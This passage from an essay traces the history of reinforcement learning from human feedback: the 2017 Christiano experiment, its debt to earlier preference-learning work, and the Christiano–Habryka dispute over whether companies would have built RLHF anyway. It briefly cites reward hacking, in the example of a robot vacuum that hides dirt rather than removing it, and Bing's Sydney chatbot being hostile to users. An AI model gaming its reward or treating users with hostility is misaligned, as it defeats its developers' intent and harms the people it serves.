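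The older methods could also accommodate the new components. In the framework of Wirth and colleagues, a program that has learned a utility function can often use a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy. The 2017 team did this with two standard algorithms that it barely adjusted. Akrour and colleagues had also anticipated the move to short clips. At the end of the APRIL paper, they observed that an expert may dislike a demonstration because of one fragment, and proposed learning preferences about fragments.

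Riad Akrour later gave a view of the experiment from inside the older field. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, calls it one of the first implementations with deep networks and lists its "main concessions" to scale:

- The program no longer designs behavior in order to ask about it. It picks clips from whatever the policy happened to do.
- Three networks stand in for a proper estimate of uncertainty about the reward.
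- The rule for choosing questions looks only for disagreement between those networks, which may waste questions on behavior that no good policy would produce.

On this view, the 2017 team scaled up the older methods by simplifying them. Akrour also credits the team with a large study of non-expert users, at a time when most researchers in the field used simulated users.

The simplifications also give reason to doubt that the assembly was routine. Preference researchers had been trying to ask fewer questions, which made their methods more elaborate. Akrour and colleagues' 2014 method taught a Nao humanoid robot to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand. It needed about 10 answers when the program distinguished 13 states, and 24 when it distinguished 20 and the pose took twice as many actions to reach. Atari screens have far too many possible states to list individually.

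In 2017, Christiano's team instead asked far more questions and made each one much quicker to answer. This went against the field's usual measure of success. Wirth's (2017) doctoral thesis, examined in the same month that the team released its paper, was still titled *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

Later work suggests that the team could have simplified further. Akrour describes a 2024 study in which a single reward model and random questions about the policy's latest behavior beat more complicated methods. OpenAI also trained its language models without active query selection. Finding out which parts of a method are unnecessary is useful, although a table listing the parts doesn't show this contribution.

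### Is scaling a contribution?

Most of the machine learning researchers Christiano remembers talking to before 2017 expected that the method would not work at a larger scale, so the experiment gave them a reason to change their minds. If everyone had already expected it to work, running it at that scale would have been mostly an engineering achievement.

This is one person's memory of private conversations, but other evidence fits it. Researchers who used live human feedback had kept to tasks that an agent could learn quickly. Jaques's chatbot team still doubted in 2019 that such feedback would scale.

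The experiment therefore added knowledge even where its ideas were not new. It showed that human judgment cost about as much as computing, which nobody could have worked out from the older experiments. Their tasks were about as hard as balancing a pole on a cart, a task the 2017 team included for comparison.

The 2017 team made human feedback scale only for organizations that can hire judges and want one shared goal, such as a company building a chatbot. Akrour points out that deep methods still need at least 500 answers, which is too many for one user. Akrour's project aims to help farmers decide when to plant, water and fertilize, and each farmer may want a different balance between yield and cost. Spreading the questions over several contractors, as the 2017 team did, defeats the purpose of learning one person's preferences.

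### The case that the motive mattered

Another argument is that, although the parts were old, the safety motive changed what the team built with them, when the team built it and what it tried next. The hidden rewards and the tests of frozen reward models are the best evidence on whether the motive changed what the team built.

The dates are stronger evidence. Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015, when no company had a product that needed it. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, helped him try the method on language models built from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. A team looking for a product might have stopped there, but Irving started a larger language team in 2018 because he and Christiano thought language was the most important setting for studying alignment. That team had to build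 much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

The same group took the work from there to a product. Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, whose summarization work came to seem ready for commercial use. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which produced InstructGPT. Others studied tasks in which people need an AI system's help to judge the work. A company interested only in better summaries would have had less reason to fund this second project in 2020.

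The plans for the next step, debate and breaking tasks into parts, have a weaker record. Christiano conceded that both had needed much larger models than expected. The forecast was that they would start to work in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, which turned out to be about 100 times too small. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the early work having had much impact. If the follow-up research had to wait for larger models, safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

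Christiano and colleagues also took little theory from safety research. In 2016 Christiano had proposed "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which an agent receives feedback on only some of its experience. Kaufmann and colleagues note that early discussions of it concerned absolute feedback, which makes it a complement to learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their method "could also be seen" as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework from Berkeley in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward. They were noting a resemblance and did not take any part of their algorithm from that framework.

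Safety research also had some influence on preference learning. Preference researchers had long complained that rewards were hard to write, and safety researchers added the more worrying problem that a system could exploit a badly written one. In their December 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues listed reward hacking first among their reasons to avoid hand-written rewards. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that covers dirt instead of removing it.

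### The case that companies would have built it anyway

Language researchers had practical reasons to learn from people's preferences long before ChatGPT. Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues applied preference learning to dialogue control in 2012, in one of the ten papers the 2017 team listed as related work. Translation and summarization researchers were training on human judgments by 2018 and 2019. A company selling a chatbot wants answers that customers like, and asking people which answer they prefer is a natural way to get them.

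Christiano used a version of this argument in early 2023 to defend RLHF research against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. Christiano wrote that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF had not yet made much difference to companies' profits. Christiano expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought that by then others would have been increasingly certain to develop it.

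Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. He also argued that companies had been slow to develop a method they were supposedly bound to develop. He said that in the 1.5 years since GPT-3 came out, no capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI and Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

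Habryka also complained that people had earlier defended RLHF work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them, while its defenders now said it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had never doubted RLHF would come sooner or later. He thought doing it early was valuable because researchers could start on the next problem, and because it gave developers a cleaner method than the improvised ones they might otherwise have adopted.

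The two then argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano compared two versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, and saw real but modest differences. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its conversational format, its easy access, and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. Habryka answered that good training dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave finer control over what the model would refuse to say.

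According to another participant, the supervised version had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highest. Both versions therefore used human judgments, so the difference between them is better evidence about the reinforcement learning step than about human feedback in general.

Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was hostile to users after its release in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as some people guessed, its behavior suggested that a chatbot without RLHF could not succeed commercially. But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. One participant thought the supervised training had been poor, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

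They also disagreed about who else would have built the method. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. He argued that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka thought this was a poor test because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have been persuaded not to do it. He thought an RLHF team at an organization with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence.

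A third participant posed a dilemma, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it made AI more dangerous. Christiano replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of any work is that things get done sooner and in a different way. This is a good reply, because few inventions would count as contributions if they had to be things nobody else would ever have made.

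### Checking the claims against the dates

Habryka's claim is too strong as stated. Lambert and colleagues list two DeepMind papers from 2022 that used RLHF for specific goals and appeared before ChatGPT, one by Amelia Glaese and colleagues on reducing harm and one by Jacob Menick and colleagues on accuracy. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had moved there from OpenAI. The two papers are therefore consistent with the narrower claim that no company without ties to the original group is known to have built such a pipeline before ChatGPT.

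OpenAI had publicly described its language methods in 2019 and 2020, so a competitor didn't need to invent anything. Yet Google's LaMDA chatbot had no RLHF in early 2022, according to the participant who discussed Sydney. Christiano's account implies that competitors didn't yet think the method was worth the trouble, while Habryka's implies that they had failed to see its value. We can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

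Academic work supports Christiano better. Böhm's summarizer appeared at the same time as OpenAI's first language paper, and Kreutzer's translator came a year earlier, though it was only partly independent of the 2017 experiment. Outside language, Lambert notes that researchers extended TAMER to neural networks within about a year of the 2017 paper. By 2019 several groups were close to the method, and at least one of them would probably have found the last steps before long.

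The evidence therefore supports Christiano's view that the method would have arrived anyway and Habryka's view that it would not have arrived by 2022. The length of the delay is much less certain. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Those guesses are about AI as a whole, so RLHF itself could have arrived years later even if the effect on AI progress was small.

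### Evidence that could decide between them

If the 2017 work was mostly assembly, another competent group with the same computers should have got similar results without many new tricks. Researchers could still test this by taking Akrour's 2014 method, replacing its utility function and policy with the 2017 networks, and counting how many further changes it needs to learn Pong. If it needs almost none, the assembly was easy. If it fails until someone reinvents short clips, parallel training and a way to choose questions that takes less computation, the 2017 team deserves more credit than the table suggests.

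If the motive mattered, the team should have kept going when a commercially minded group would have stopped. Its persistence after the disappointing LSTM prototype fits this, but Christiano's account comes from memory and leaves out what OpenAI's managers hoped to gain. Planning documents from 2016 to 2018 would be better evidence, especially if they show which other projects competed for the same staff and computers. They would count in favor of the motive if they justified the language work as preparation for debate, and against it if they justified the work by future products.

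If commercial need was enough to prompt similar projects, companies with no ties to the original group should have started them soon after GPT-3 showed in 2020 that language models could be useful. Publications are a poor guide to when projects began, because companies keep some work secret and publish the rest late. The most useful records would be dated internal proposals from Google, Meta or Microsoft between mid-2020 and November 2022. Projects that began later, probably including the chat models that Meta released in 2023, can't settle the question, because by then ChatGPT had shown that the method could produce a popular product.
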